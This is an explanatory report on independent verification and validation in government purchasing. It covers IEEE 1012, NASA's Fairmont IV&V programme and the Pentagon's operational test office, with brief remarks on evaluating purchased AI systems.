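# Independent verification and validation in government purchases of AI systems

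## What is independent verification and validation, and independent of whom?

Independent verification and validation (IV&V) is the checking of a system by an organisation separate from both its developer and the office managing its delivery. Governments use it, in addition to the developer's own testing, for software whose failure could kill people, lose a mission or waste a lot of money. Agencies have long had to decide whether a system is fit for use when somebody else built it and the people who know most about it want the sale to go through. That decision is harder when the system uses artificial intelligence (AI).

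The evaluator is the public body or contractor that does the independent checking. The project office is the part of government that manages the purchase and is responsible for its cost and schedule. The deciding official is the person who accepts the remaining risk and approves use. Independent checking keeps an unsafe system out of service only if the evaluator finds the problem, the finding reaches the deciding official, and that official has some duty to act on it. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. For example, better tests don't help if the evaluator's report never leaves the project office.

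### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a system meets its written requirements, and validation checks that it does what its users need in real use. In *Information Technology* (2011), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, says verification ensures that "you built the product right" and validation that "you built the right product". The usual reference for both is IEEE 1012, a standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. In the 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005), verification produces objective evidence that software conforms to its requirements at each stage of its life. Validation produces evidence that the software satisfies its intended use and solves the right problem, for instance that it implements the business rules and rests on proper assumptions.

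Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit in the United Kingdom, shows how a system can pass verification but fail validation. The software reduces the award as earnings rise, based on the pay a claimant receives within a monthly assessment period. If a claimant's period starts on the 28th, which is also payday, and the 28th is a Sunday, the employer pays on the Friday before. That salary then falls in the same period as the previous one, and the next period may have none. The legal scholar Jed Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, traces the problem to the design of the computer system, which counted some claimants' income twice in some months and not at all in others.

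Claimants sued, and in June 2020 the Court of Appeal decided *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson & Ors*. As Claire Hall explains in *UC and 'double payment' of wages*, the judges disagreed with the High Court and accepted the department's reading of the regulation, but they found it irrational that the department had provided no other way of calculating these claimants' income. The software therefore followed the written rule, and a tester who compared the two would have passed it. Running a year of ordinary paydays through the system would have exposed the fault. The rule had to be changed first, and according to a ministerial answer on the website Parallel Parliament, the government laid new legislation that October so that it could move a salary payment into a different assessment period.

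In a contrasting case, federal officials revealed in 2023 that a number of states were making errors in automatic renewals for Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. If the software could not automatically renew one member of a family, it did not automatically renew any of them, and if the family then failed to return a form, they all lost cover. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families pointed out in *State Response Due Today on Ex Parte Noncompliance Issue Impacting Kids Coverage* (2023) that this happened even where the state had information confirming that some of them, mostly children, were still eligible. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency responsible, announced in *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) that nearly 500,000 people would regain their cover. The systems broke federal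 rules, so verification should have been enough to catch the fault, provided that somebody had included the federal rule in the requirements.

The National Research Council observed in *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) that many practitioners treat verification and validation as a single effort to make sure that software works. The distinction is worth keeping in a government purchase because a contract normally commits the supplier to the specification, so a supplier that meets a bad specification is usually still owed payment.

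IEEE 1012 is voluntary, but agencies build on it. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) repeats its definition of verification. In *Verification, Validation, Reviews, and Audits for Digital Computer Software*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission endorsed the 2004 edition, with exceptions, for the safety systems of nuclear plants. The current edition (IEEE, 2025), which replaced the 2016 edition, covers whole systems and hardware as well as software. The two tests are still whether a product conforms to its requirements and whether it satisfies users' needs.

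### Three kinds of independence

The 2004 edition of the IEEE standard divides independence into technical, managerial and financial parts. GAO's July 2024 report on the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), *DHS Financial Management Systems*, uses the same three.

Technical independence means that the evaluator uses its own staff and methods and decides for itself what to examine. Its staff take no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem, because people who wrote a program tend to overlook the errors that follow from their own assumptions. For the same reason, the evaluator should use its own tools. If a separate simulator or compiler would cost too much, the evaluator may share the developer's, but should test it first, since a flaw in a shared tool can hide a flaw in the software.

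Managerial independence means that the evaluator decides what to examine and reports its findings without needing approval from the project's managers. Under the IEEE definition, the evaluator chooses which parts of the system to test, which techniques to use and when to test, and it sends its findings to the developer and programme management at the same time. Financial independence means that neither the developer nor the project office controls the evaluator's budget. Without it, a project that runs short of money can spend the testing budget on finishing the product.

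Technical independence mainly affects whether the evaluator finds a problem, and managerial independence mainly affects whether the finding reaches the official who makes the decision. Financial independence affects both. None of the three gives the evaluator any say in what that official decides.

Sources differ on whom the evaluator must be independent of. IEEE defines IV&V as independent of the development organisation, and its test of financial independence concerns only that organisation. The National Research Council wanted the IV&V budget kept outside both the programme's and the contractor's teams. It also reproduced a 1992 letter in which NASA's headquarters safety office described the evaluator as "neither the developer nor the acquirer of the software". Independence from both suits government purchases better, because the project office wants to deliver as much as the supplier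 does, and an evaluator independent of the supplier may still depend on the project office for its contract.

When DHS hired an IV&V contractor in June 2021 for its new financial systems, the contract's stated purpose was to support the programme management office's own oversight. The contractor reviewed that office's risk register each month and checked its documents for gaps. This may well have been useful, but it is closer to helping the project office than to checking on it. In 2011, GAO had examined eight large DHS technology purchases and found that all eight only partly met its standards for independence. DHS then wrote guidance that incorporated the elements of effective IV&V, but later folded it into a general engineering guidebook. By 2024, GAO found that the guidebook did not fully include any of the ten elements.

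### Five ways to organise the checking

Few evaluators have all three kinds of independence in full. In an annex to the 2004 edition, IEEE describes five common arrangements and grades each kind of independence as rigorous, conditional or minimal.

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | An organisation separate from the developer | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
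| Modified | A separate organisation that reports to the prime integrator | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who built the system | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, who attend the same reviews as the development team | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

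The US Navy used the classical form for its Trident submarines, where one naval laboratory wrote the software and another checked it. In the modified form, a prime integrator, the organisation in charge of building the whole system, hires both the developers and the evaluator. IEEE rates this evaluator's finances as rigorously independent because the integrator sets aside a separate budget. The National Research Council was more critical because the evaluator takes its direction and funding from the same organisation as the developers. The Council's view better fits the definition of financial independence above, since a separate budget protects little if the integrator can change it.

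However, Air Force representatives told the Council that the farther an evaluator is from daily development, the longer its findings take to reach the people who can use them. The integrated form gives up some technical independence to try to shorten that delay, and the internal form gains staff who already know the system. The Air Force still judged IV&V worth having because its evaluators had caught errors that would otherwise have been missed, and because it believed that the mere presence of a capable team made developers more careful.

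### Scaling the checking to the harm

IEEE ties the amount of checking to an integrity level from 1 to 4, which combines how bad an error's consequences would be with how likely the system is to enter a state that contributes to the error. Catastrophic consequences include loss of life and "extensive financial or social loss". An error with catastrophic consequences is level 4 if the contributing state is probable and level 3 if it is infrequent. An error that only inconveniences an operator is level 2 at most. Higher levels bring more compulsory tasks, a wider range of abnormal conditions to examine and more formal methods. Regulations generally require classical IV&V at level 4, while the modified form suits level 3. The current edition, IEEE (2025), retains a four-level scheme with minimum tasks for each level.

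An office system can therefore rank high. Software that wrongly ends health cover for several hundred thousand people injures no one directly, but the result can fairly be called "extensive social loss". Several combinations of consequence and likelihood allow either of two levels, and a project office in a hurry has a reason to choose the lower one. US federal policy draws a comparable line for AI, defining it as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety.

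### Where an evaluator can enter a purchase

A purchase begins when the future users and the project office write down what the system must do. An evaluator can already make an independent cost estimate and assess whether these requirements are valid. At this stage, someone might have asked how Universal Credit would handle an early payday. IEEE wants checking to run alongside development rather than at its end, because late corrections cost more.

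The next stage is the solicitation, the document in which a contracting officer, the official authorized to sign for the government, invites bids and sets out the terms. An evaluator can review the draft, as the DHS contractor did for two of the department's financial systems. If the terms give the evaluator no right to see test results or to receive notice of changes, the agency will have to negotiate for those rights later, when it has less leverage. Before the government picks a supplier at the award stage, an evaluator can test the bidders' claims. During design and integration, according to GAO's outline of the work, the evaluator compares the design with the requirements, looks for security weaknesses and checks whether the parts work together.

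Acceptance is the customer's decision to take delivery, informed by formal tests that often follow the specification. An operational test, in which typical users try the system in realistic conditions, is better for validation. Authorisation follows, when the deciding official accepts the remaining risk and approves use. A waiver is a formal decision to let a system go into use without meeting a requirement. A hold point is a stage that a project may not pass until a stated check is complete. DHS, for example, divided its purchases into four phases, each ending in a review at which the chair of an Acquisition Review Board decided whether the programme was ready to go on. GAO had earlier found more than 40 major programmes that the board had not reviewed at all.

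Congress has sometimes withheld funding until an agency arranges for IV&V. For the 2007 fiscal year, it made money for three DHS programmes conditional on the department certifying that it had an IV&V agent under contract. The condition did not require anyone to resolve the agent's findings.

Once the system is in operation, its real users start using it, and it begins to change through repairs, updates and new uses. After each substantial change, the conclusions reached at acceptance may no longer hold.

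Other kinds of checking overlap with IV&V along the way:

- Quality assurance is the routine work by which a developer or project keeps to its own procedures, and IV&V comes in addition to it.
- An audit compares records and conduct with set criteria, often after the event.
- Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard, and IV&V can supply evidence for it.
- Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail or misbehave, and an evaluator may use it as one technique among several.

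### What an agency buys when it buys AI

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that its developer sets by training it on data. An agency may obtain the model itself and run a fixed copy on its own computers. It may instead pay for a hosted service, in which the supplier runs the model and the agency sends requests over a network. Or it may buy a product that contains a model, such as software for sorting applications, perhaps from a vendor that rents the model from another company. An evaluator of a hosted service commonly has black-box access, meaning access to the system's inputs and outputs but not its code, weights or training data. A vendor that rents the model in its product may also have only black-box access to that model.

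Evaluators had a milder version of this problem with ordinary commercial software. In the 2004 edition, IEEE suggests substitutes for when the usual documents are missing. The evaluator can run the product on a range of inputs and check the answers, though this misses errors that don't show in the output. It can also read the developer's own test results, which IEEE concedes is "not a totally independent analysis", or study how the product performed for earlier customers, whose conditions may have been different. The evaluation of a bought-in service focuses, according to the trade publication GCN, on how well the vendor ran its own tests, which means much of the evaluator's technical independence is only nominal.

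With AI, the system in use may also stop matching the one that was tested. *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a final draft on verification and validation from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, warns that some AI systems change during deployment through software updates, improved algorithms or new data. The system's surroundings can change too, until the inputs no longer resemble the training data. An agency that runs its own copy of a model controls when it changes. The supplier of a hosted service can replace the model without changing the product name. Unless the contract requires notice and a fresh test, the deciding official's signed approval may then refer to a system that no longer exists.

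## How does NASA's independent software review work, and what has it achieved?

NASA's IV&V Program in Fairmont, West Virginia, is a permanent organisation that checks software other people write for NASA's spacecraft. It has more than 275 people, according to NASA's *Katherine Johnson IV&V Facility*. They work under better conditions than most AI evaluators can expect, because they can read the code, they follow a project for years, and the projects pay only a small part of the cost.

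### From Challenger to Fairmont

The programme grew out of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Software did not cause the accident. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated it, wrote an appendix to the commission's report. He criticised the slipping safety margins of the Shuttle's engines but called its software checking "of the highest quality". He described a separate group that took "an adversary attitude" to the developers and tested each release as if it were the customer. Managers had recently suggested cutting these expensive tests. Feynman objected that even a small change to one part of a program can cause errors in another.

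The commission had recommended an outside audit of NASA's risk assessment, and the auditors were more critical. In January 1988 they reported that IBM, which wrote the Shuttle's main flight software, was also doing the "independent" checking. They recommended moving that responsibility outside the Shuttle programme and the NASA centres that developed and operated the Shuttle. A House committee also called for IV&V in March, and in May NASA expanded a contract with Intermetrics to provide it. The National Research Council, which had convened the audit panel, recounts this history in a 1992 interim report.

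The Shuttle's project office was reluctant to keep the contractors who evaluated its software. It cut their staff from 40 to 24, dropped nine of their fifteen areas of work, and planned to end the contract by October 1992. This would have saved $3.2 million a year out of roughly $100 million spent on the software. The office agreed that the evaluators had been useful, but it considered its own process mature and thought the money might be better spent elsewhere. GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1991), however, had just recommended an evaluator outside the Shuttle programme's control.

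Meanwhile, in NASA's appropriation for the 1992 fiscal year, Congress required the agency to give West Virginia University $10 million for an IV&V facility, which the university's research corporation completed in May 1994. The Council's interim report opposed the Shuttle office's plan, and NASA made IV&V a permanent part of the Shuttle programme. The Council published its full study in 1993, and NASA dates the Fairmont programme from the same year. NASA credits both the Council and the Challenger commission for the programme.

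### What the 1993 study found

The National Research Council described IV&V by its orientation, scope and independence. IV&V can be oriented toward the process, checking whether developers follow their procedures, or toward the product, checking the requirements, design, code and tests. Its scope can be comprehensive, focused on the most critical functions, or little more than monitoring. On the Shuttle, the IV&V contractors' work was product-oriented and focused mainly on ascent and descent. They had good technical independence but little managerial or financial independence, because the Shuttle office funded and directed their work.

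An incident in May 1992 suggests the consequences of this. On its first flight, the shuttle Endeavour was supposed to meet and repair a communications satellite, but the software routine that calculated the engine firings for the rendezvous failed to converge on an answer. The routine stored the shuttle's position and velocity in double precision, with roughly twice as many digits as single precision, but stored the limits on the calculation in single precision. The crew nearly abandoned the rescue before staff on the ground sent up a value that worked. A senior member of IBM's technical staff said afterwards that the company had coded the software properly and it had passed all its preflight tests. This was true, since NASA's requirements specified the precision of these variables, so the software, as with Universal Credit, passed verification but failed in use.

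Intermetrics had come close to finding the error. After an earlier problem with precision, the board that controlled changes to the Shuttle's software asked for other cases, and Intermetrics built a tool that found more than 3,400 places where the main software mixed the two precisions. To save money, the project office then restricted the detailed analysis to safety-critical functions, and it did not class the rendezvous routine as safety-critical. The National Research Council thought that Intermetrics "may well have discovered" the error if it had been free to continue. That is a judgement about what might have happened, but Intermetrics already had the right method and was working through the right list when the project office restricted the analysis.

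The Council therefore repeated the 1988 recommendation to put responsibility for IV&V outside the Shuttle programme and the centres involved in it. It also wanted the evaluators to examine some functions that nobody had labelled critical.

### Which missions get reviewed

NASA independently reviews only some of its software. Greg Blaney, then director of the IV&V programme, said on NASA's podcast *Small Steps, Giant Leaps* (2020) that the programme at first had no selection criteria and that selection was "kind of subjective". By 2020 NASA's rules called for IV&V on all category 1 missions, which he described as rated to carry people, and on category 2 missions with class A or B software, which he described as expensive or very important to the agency. Even on these missions, the evaluators examine only the most critical capabilities.

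A rule of this kind works only if the evaluators know what software exists. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Independent Verification and Validation of Software* (2003) found that NASA had not given the Fairmont facility a complete list of its software projects. The facility therefore could not advise managers to apply the selection criteria to projects it did not know about.

IV&V also depends on funding. NASA lost two Mars missions in 1999, and Aviation Week's *NASA LACKS IV&V* reported the inspector general's finding that neither had received IV&V because funds were tight. NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014) describes how the agency chose projects for review. The Office of the Chief Engineer collected a list of software under development from every NASA location and picked the projects with the greatest likelihood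 of failure and the worst consequences. A board under the head of safety then recommended which of these to fund. For the 2014 fiscal year, the agency identified 17 projects but could pay for only 13.

The remaining four projects had to accept the risk or find another way to reduce it. NASA's guidance let such projects obtain a waiver, but the inspector general found that the guidance did not require them to record why they had accepted the risk. NASA agreed to have projects assess and document the risk. This change was sensible because a deciding official who sees no IV&V findings might otherwise assume that an evaluator had looked and found no problems.

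### What the evaluators do at each stage

NASA Tech Briefs' *Bill Jackson*, a 2006 interview with the programme's deputy director, sets out the sequence. The evaluators begin with a criticality assessment, in which they go over all of a mission's software to decide which parts are critical or risky, and they concentrate on those. They then follow the developers:

1. While the developers write the requirements, the evaluators look for mistakes in them, including in how the system's requirements are divided between software and everything else.
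2. They examine the design to learn how the code is supposed to meet those requirements.
3. They analyse the code itself, partly by reading it and partly with automated tools.
4. They study the developers' test plans and look for conditions that the tests leave out.
5. They report any remaining concerns at the project's own readiness review and again at a final review for the agency.

If a project takes three years to develop its software, the evaluators stay for all three. Like IEEE, Jackson cited the cost of late corrections as the reason for starting early.

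Blaney said the evaluators ask whether the software will do what it should, avoid doing what it should not, and respond properly under adverse conditions. To check the last of these, they can run especially critical software on a simulator and feed it errors. The 1993 study criticised the Shuttle's developers for inspections that gave little attention to crew mistakes, hardware failures and other unusual events, although an earlier study for NASA had found that rare conditions were the leading cause of problems in late testing. An evaluator who tests only normal conditions is likely to repeat the developer's work.

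### What happens to a finding

The Shuttle programme graded each software error by its possible consequences, regardless of its likelihood. A severity 1 error could destroy the Shuttle or kill its crew. Severity 1N errors were just as dangerous but could occur only in circumstances that established procedures or physical limits were supposed to prevent. Severity 2 errors threatened the mission's objectives, severity 3 errors had a workaround, and severities 4 and 5 were minor errors in code or documents.

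The evaluators recorded errors in Discrepancy Reports, and a board in which they took part made the final decision on changes to the software. The programme could also waive a known error and repair it later or not at all. One flight in 1992 had 50 waivers for the main software, three of them for severity 1N errors. The evaluators also found seven severity 1 errors in the software for aborting a flight, and the programme waived six. Each of those waivers may have been reasonable, but they show that a serious finding can reach the deciding officials without leading to a repair before flight.

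The board that ruled on the evaluators' findings also controlled what they could investigate. The National Research Council warned that the evaluators had "no higher authority" to appeal to if they disagreed with its rulings.

Today's programme does have a higher authority, but it still depends heavily on persuasion. Blaney, the programme's director, described three NASA projects that would eventually have to exchange data but were each giving the same item a different identifying code. The projects proposed to reconcile the codes later with a spreadsheet. Blaney said he had to talk them into a common set of codes himself, which took "probably a year".

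### Who pays, and who can stop a launch

The agency pays for most of the work, so a project cannot usually save money by shrinking its own review. According to Blaney, this lets the evaluators move quickly through areas where a developer is doing well and examine its weak areas closely. The independence is not complete, however, because about a quarter of the programme's 2020 budget came from individual NASA projects or from outside customers such as the Department of Energy.

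The programme reports to the Office of Safety and Mission Assurance at NASA headquarters on the substance of its work, and to the Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland on administration, including personnel and procurement. This is a clear improvement on the Shuttle contract, but it falls short of the 1988 advice to keep IV&V away from the centres that build the systems, because Goddard develops missions that the programme reviews. The reporting line to headquarters probably matters more, since the official there is not trying to deliver any particular spacecraft.

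As Jackson described it, the programme cannot stop a launch, but its evaluators are guaranteed a hearing before senior officials. At the last review before flight, they tell NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer which software they examined, raise any concerns and say whether they believe that software will meet the mission's needs. The officials also learn which software nobody in Fairmont examined. The review is a hold point, but the evaluators only supply evidence to it.

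### The evidence that it works

The Shuttle record is still the best evidence. Between 1988 and 1992, the contractors wrote or prompted 37 Discrepancy Reports on errors that the developers' own process had missed. Twelve were severity 1, and four of those concerned how the main software, written by IBM, worked with the backup software, written by the aerospace company Rockwell. One of the four errors could have shut down all the Shuttle's main engines, and the other three could have destroyed the vehicle if the crew had needed the backup during an aborted ascent. The National Research Council explained that each developer had reason to look mainly at its own components, while the evaluator's job included checking how they worked together.

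By IBM's own measures, its internal checks caught about 98 percent of errors before the first release of each version. Only eight severity 1 errors remained in code that flew, and none occurred in flight. IBM, Rockwell and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center protested that the evidence did not justify calling their parts of the process inadequate without IV&V. The Council replied that its criticism applied to the process as a whole. The interface errors support the Council's point, because each developer could be right about its own software even when the combination was dangerous.

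It is hard to know whether the review was worth its price. NASA put the cost of replacing Challenger at about $2 billion. At $3.2 million a year, IV&V would have paid for itself if it lowered the annual chance of losing a shuttle by about one in 600, not counting the value of any lives saved. No one could measure so small a change, and the Council said that an accurate assessment of the risk was impossible. It also rejected a fall in the number of errors found as a measure of safety, since a single error can cause a disaster, and it rejected the lack of an accident so far as well.

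The Fairmont programme's own figures are harder to interpret. Blaney said that it finds critical errors in the phase of work in which they arise about 96 percent of the time, that developers accept 95 or 96 percent of its findings, and that customer satisfaction is about 99 percent. The first figure measures how early errors are found and cannot include errors that the evaluators never found. The high acceptance rate probably means that most findings are correct, although evaluators who avoided contentious issues would also score well. Customer satisfaction is a doubtful measure because the programme's job includes giving customers unwelcome news. NASA (2023) reported that the programme had identified, mitigated and closed 26 high-priority risks affecting 15 projects in the 2022 fiscal year, but it gave no count of problems that the evaluators missed.

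Blaney said that industry typically claims a return of ten dollars for every dollar spent on IV&V, but that he had given up trying to produce a figure for NASA. Its missions are one of a kind, and nobody flies the same spacecraft with and without a review to compare the results. A simple comparison between reviewed and unreviewed missions would also mislead, because NASA deliberately sends the riskiest software to Fairmont.

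Neither of the inspector general's audits tested how many errors the evaluators catch. In 2003 the auditors examined whether NASA was considering the right projects, and in 2014 whether it was spending the programme's money well. In the 2014 audit, they found that NASA had paid about $82.8 million over 20 years to run the original Fairmont building, which it did not own and had no legal duty to maintain. They estimated that cheaper arrangements could free up to $9.7 million for reviews over four years. One way to measure how many errors the evaluators catch would be to plant known errors in a copy of the software and count how many they report.

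### Starliner in December 2019

Boeing built the Starliner capsule under contract to NASA to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Its first flight, without a crew, began on 20 December 2019. The capsule read the time from its Atlas V rocket at the wrong moment, so its clock was about 11 hours off. After separating from the rocket, it behaved as though it were at a different point in the mission, burned too much propellant and could not reach the station. While the capsule was in orbit, engineers searched for other faults and found an error in the sequence for discarding the service module, which carries the main thrusters. The error might have driven the module back into the capsule. Boeing sent up a correction, and the capsule landed safely on 22 December.

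Boeing had tested the flight in segments because it judged them more practical than a continuous run from launch to docking, which would have taken more than a day. Its test with the rocket's software stopped when the capsule separated, shortly before the wrong clock began to affect the flight. NASA said in February 2020 that the company's checks could have caught both errors. A joint review later recommended an end-to-end test before every flight, using as much of the real hardware as possible.

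NASA was partly responsible for the failure. Steve Stich, who managed its commercial crew programme, conceded in July 2020 that the agency had perhaps not assigned enough people to Boeing's software work. Blaney's rule makes a capsule rated for astronauts eligible for IV&V, but that does not establish that the evaluators at Fairmont examined the clock or the disposal sequence, so it would be unfair to count the flight simply as a miss by the IV&V programme. The clock error did sit at the boundary between two companies' products, the kind of place where the Shuttle's evaluators had found four severity 1 errors that the developers missed. A review limited to the capsule's most critical functions could overlook that boundary. A full rehearsal of the mission would probably have exposed the fault even if no one had suspected the clock.

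### Budget, staff and machine learning since 2025

Agency funding protects the programme from individual projects but not from federal budget cuts. Beard (2025), in *NASA IV&V in Fairmont faces drastic funding cut*, reported that the president's fiscal year 2026 request would cut the programme's funding from $43.3 million to $13.8 million. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) lists a request of $18.8 billion for the whole agency, about a quarter less than the year before. Beard quoted NASA's explanation that it planned to "significantly reduce and restructure" the programme while consolidating its technical oversight.

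Congress rejected most of the overall cut. The House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026) lists NASA's 2026 appropriation as about $24.4 billion, although the request for 2027 is again about $18.8 billion. The agency's total does not show how much Fairmont received, but the programme's hiring in 2026 seems inconsistent with a two-thirds budget cut.

Contractors have long done most of the work. In May 2014 the programme had 224 contractors, 44 civil servants and five university staff, and by 2020 it had 275 contractors and 51 civil servants. NASA then lost about 4,000 civil servants, nearly 22 percent of the total, in 2025, according to GAO (2026), and its administrator announced in February 2026 that hiring would resume. Goddard's staff learned from a memo of 5 May 2026, published in NASA Watch's *NASA Wallops/ NASA IV&V* (2026), that the centre would start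 moving core work into the civil service at Fairmont. By August the facility had hired 51 new civil servants, but at least some had already worked there as contractors, so it did not gain 51 additional evaluators. The change may help the programme keep its expertise, which the Council had identified as one of the hardest things to maintain on the Shuttle.

Jackson said in 2006 that the programme had spent about three years researching neural networks, programs that learn from data, because NASA was beginning to use software whose output is not fully predictable. He hoped to know how to review such systems by the time missions relied on them, five or ten years later. NASA's *For West Virginia Engineer, Home Is Where the Heart Is* (2026) profiles Fletcher Newell, an engineer who worked at the programme on AI safety for spacecraft that learn on their own. He also worked on the safety of a system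 that lands a craft by comparing its view with known terrain, and helped explore how the evaluators might use generative AI in their work.

These are research projects and assessments of particular systems, and NASA has not described a settled procedure for learned models like the one it uses for ordinary code. Some stages of that procedure should carry over, since an evaluator can still question the requirements, look for conditions the tests leave out and feed the system bad inputs. Reading the code helps less when the behaviour comes from trained weights, and an analyst cannot trace a weight back to a requirement the way Intermetrics traced the precision of a variable.

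## How does the Pentagon keep testers apart from buyers?

The US Department of Defense keeps testers apart from buyers mainly by law. Congress put the powers of the Pentagon's chief tester, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, into statute, whereas NASA could rewrite the rules that give its evaluators a hearing before launch. The director's office, known as DOT&E, oversees operational tests of new weapons and reports the results to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The law makes the office independent of the people who buy weapons but not of the Secretary, who ordered deep cuts to its staff in May 2025.

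### Why Congress created the office

Before 1983 the military services largely designed, ran and judged the tests of the weapons they wanted to buy. Two weapons discredited this arrangement, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. The M16 rifle malfunctioned in soldiers' hands in Vietnam. The Sergeant York, a tank chassis carrying two 40 mm guns and a radar, was meant to protect the Army's armoured units from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. It did badly in early trials, but the Army ordered production in 1982 anyway. The next year the Senate voted 91 to 5 for an independent test office, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) opposing recent cuts to weapons testing.

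The Sergeant York then became an early case under the new system. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the gun in August 1985, after further operational tests showed that it improved too little on existing weapons to justify its cost. By then the government had spent about $1.8 billion. Realistic testing would have been much more useful before the Army started buying the guns.

Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the performance of the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, an armoured troop carrier, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Congress responded in 1986 by widening the law to require live fire tests, in which testers fire real munitions to learn whether a vehicle and its crew would survive an attack. The test office now oversees these tests too.

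### What the law lets the office do

The director's powers come from two sections of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. The president appoints the director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent. The president may also remove the director but must tell Congress why. The director and staff are independent of every official responsible for acquisition, and the director may speak to the Secretary without anyone else's approval. In 1993 Congress removed a provision under which the director reported to the Secretary personally, and a year later it added the present, weaker right to communicate.

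The office's director may see any departmental record or data that the job requires, including data on the simulations that the services want to use in testing. The services must promptly hand over the results of their operational tests, and the director can send observers to watch the preparations and the tests.

The services' test organisations run most of the tests, but on a major programme they may not begin an operational test until the director of operational test and evaluation has approved the plan in writing, including its funding. The U.S. Code also lets the director decide how many copies of a major new system the department buys for testing. The contractor's employees may not take part in the test unless they would also support the system in combat. An outside expert who helped develop a system may not advise the director on testing it, unless the director finds in writing that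 enough has been done to ensure impartiality. The department's inspector general reviews each waiver. A computer simulation alone does not count as an operational test.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, Greg Zacharias, the office's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, said its staff check that a test is well designed, that the service carries it out properly, and that the data support the conclusions. He said test plans go back and forth many times so that nothing important is left out. The office mostly evaluates other people's evaluations, so its work depends heavily on whether its staff know the subject well enough to spot a weak test.

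After the test, the director must report whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The report goes to the Secretary, two under secretaries and the congressional defence committees. Congress must receive the same text as the Secretary, who may attach comments but cannot edit it. A major programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production (the limited early run that supplies weapons for testing and prepares the factory) until the committees have the report. This hold point addresses the risk that the project office keeps a finding to itself.

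### What the office cannot do

The office cannot stop a purchase. The law requires it to report before full-rate production, but the Secretary may order full production even if the report finds the weapon ineffective, as long as Congress has been told. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's chief buyer under President Biden, still called the office "the hammer", because the press picks up its annual report and Congress pays attention. That pressure is considerable, but it depends on others reading the findings and caring about them.

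The office also cannot keep an untested weapon from the troops. If the department decides to put a system into operational use before the full-rate production decision, the director must report as soon as practicable after the decision to use it, when the weapon may already be in service. Low-rate production can also grow very large. Lockheed Martin had delivered nearly 1,000 F-35 fighters by the time the department approved full-rate production in March 2024.

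The director may only advise on developmental testing, the earlier testing in which a developer checks whether a design meets its specifications. Congress presumably wanted to keep the director from judging a system that the office had helped to develop. As a result, the office has the least authority when defects are cheapest to fix. The office is supposed to prevent such problems, but Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the example of the KC-46 aerial tanker, whose remote viewing system did not perform as intended and needed a substantial redesign.

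The office is only partly independent financially. The programme under test pays for the test, although the director has to approve the planned funding. The president's budget must show the director's own funds separately, but the Secretary shapes the request.

### Does testing delay weapons?

Defence officials have long complained that the office slows programmes and raises their cost. Frank Kendall, who was the Pentagon's chief buyer from 2012 to 2017 and later Secretary of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office was valuable but "burdensome", and that its scope had grown. He thought some scaling back might make sense, but he valued its test planning and said that Congress saw it as an honest broker.

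GAO examined the complaint in 2015 and concluded that the office's oversight had led to few significant disputes with the services and only limited increases in programmes' costs and schedules. This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it does not support the view that the testers are a major cause of delay. But it is more than ten years old, and a few programmes could still have had serious trouble even if the average effect was small.

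In a December 2025 report, GAO found that major programmes take about 12 years on average to deliver and that delays are often blamed on problems found in testing. Even if this is accurate, testers are responsible only for delays caused by their own demands, such as extra trials that produce no new information. When a test reveals a fault, most of the delay comes from repairing it, and without the test the troops would discover the fault themselves.

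GAO wanted testers brought in earlier to help shape a programme's acquisition strategy. It also recommended repeated small tests, more user feedback and wider use of digital twins, which are detailed computer models of a particular system. The department agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Senator Warren's office wrote in August 2026 that the department had not yet acted on any of them. Earlier testing is a better answer to the complaint than less testing, because it addresses the real cause of delay, which is finding problems late.

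### The reorganisation of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. He also put all its senior executives on leave and ended its contractor support within seven days. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed the fielding of weapons. He expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon said in a release that they would return the office to the role Congress intended and place greater trust in the services.

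The critics included people from both testing and buying. Zacharias said the remaining staff would "unquestionably fail at their mission". LaPlante, who had been responsible for buying weapons, said a programme's managers and builders may not tell you whether you tested it properly. His opinion carries particular weight because the office's reports could reflect badly on programmes he oversaw. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless.

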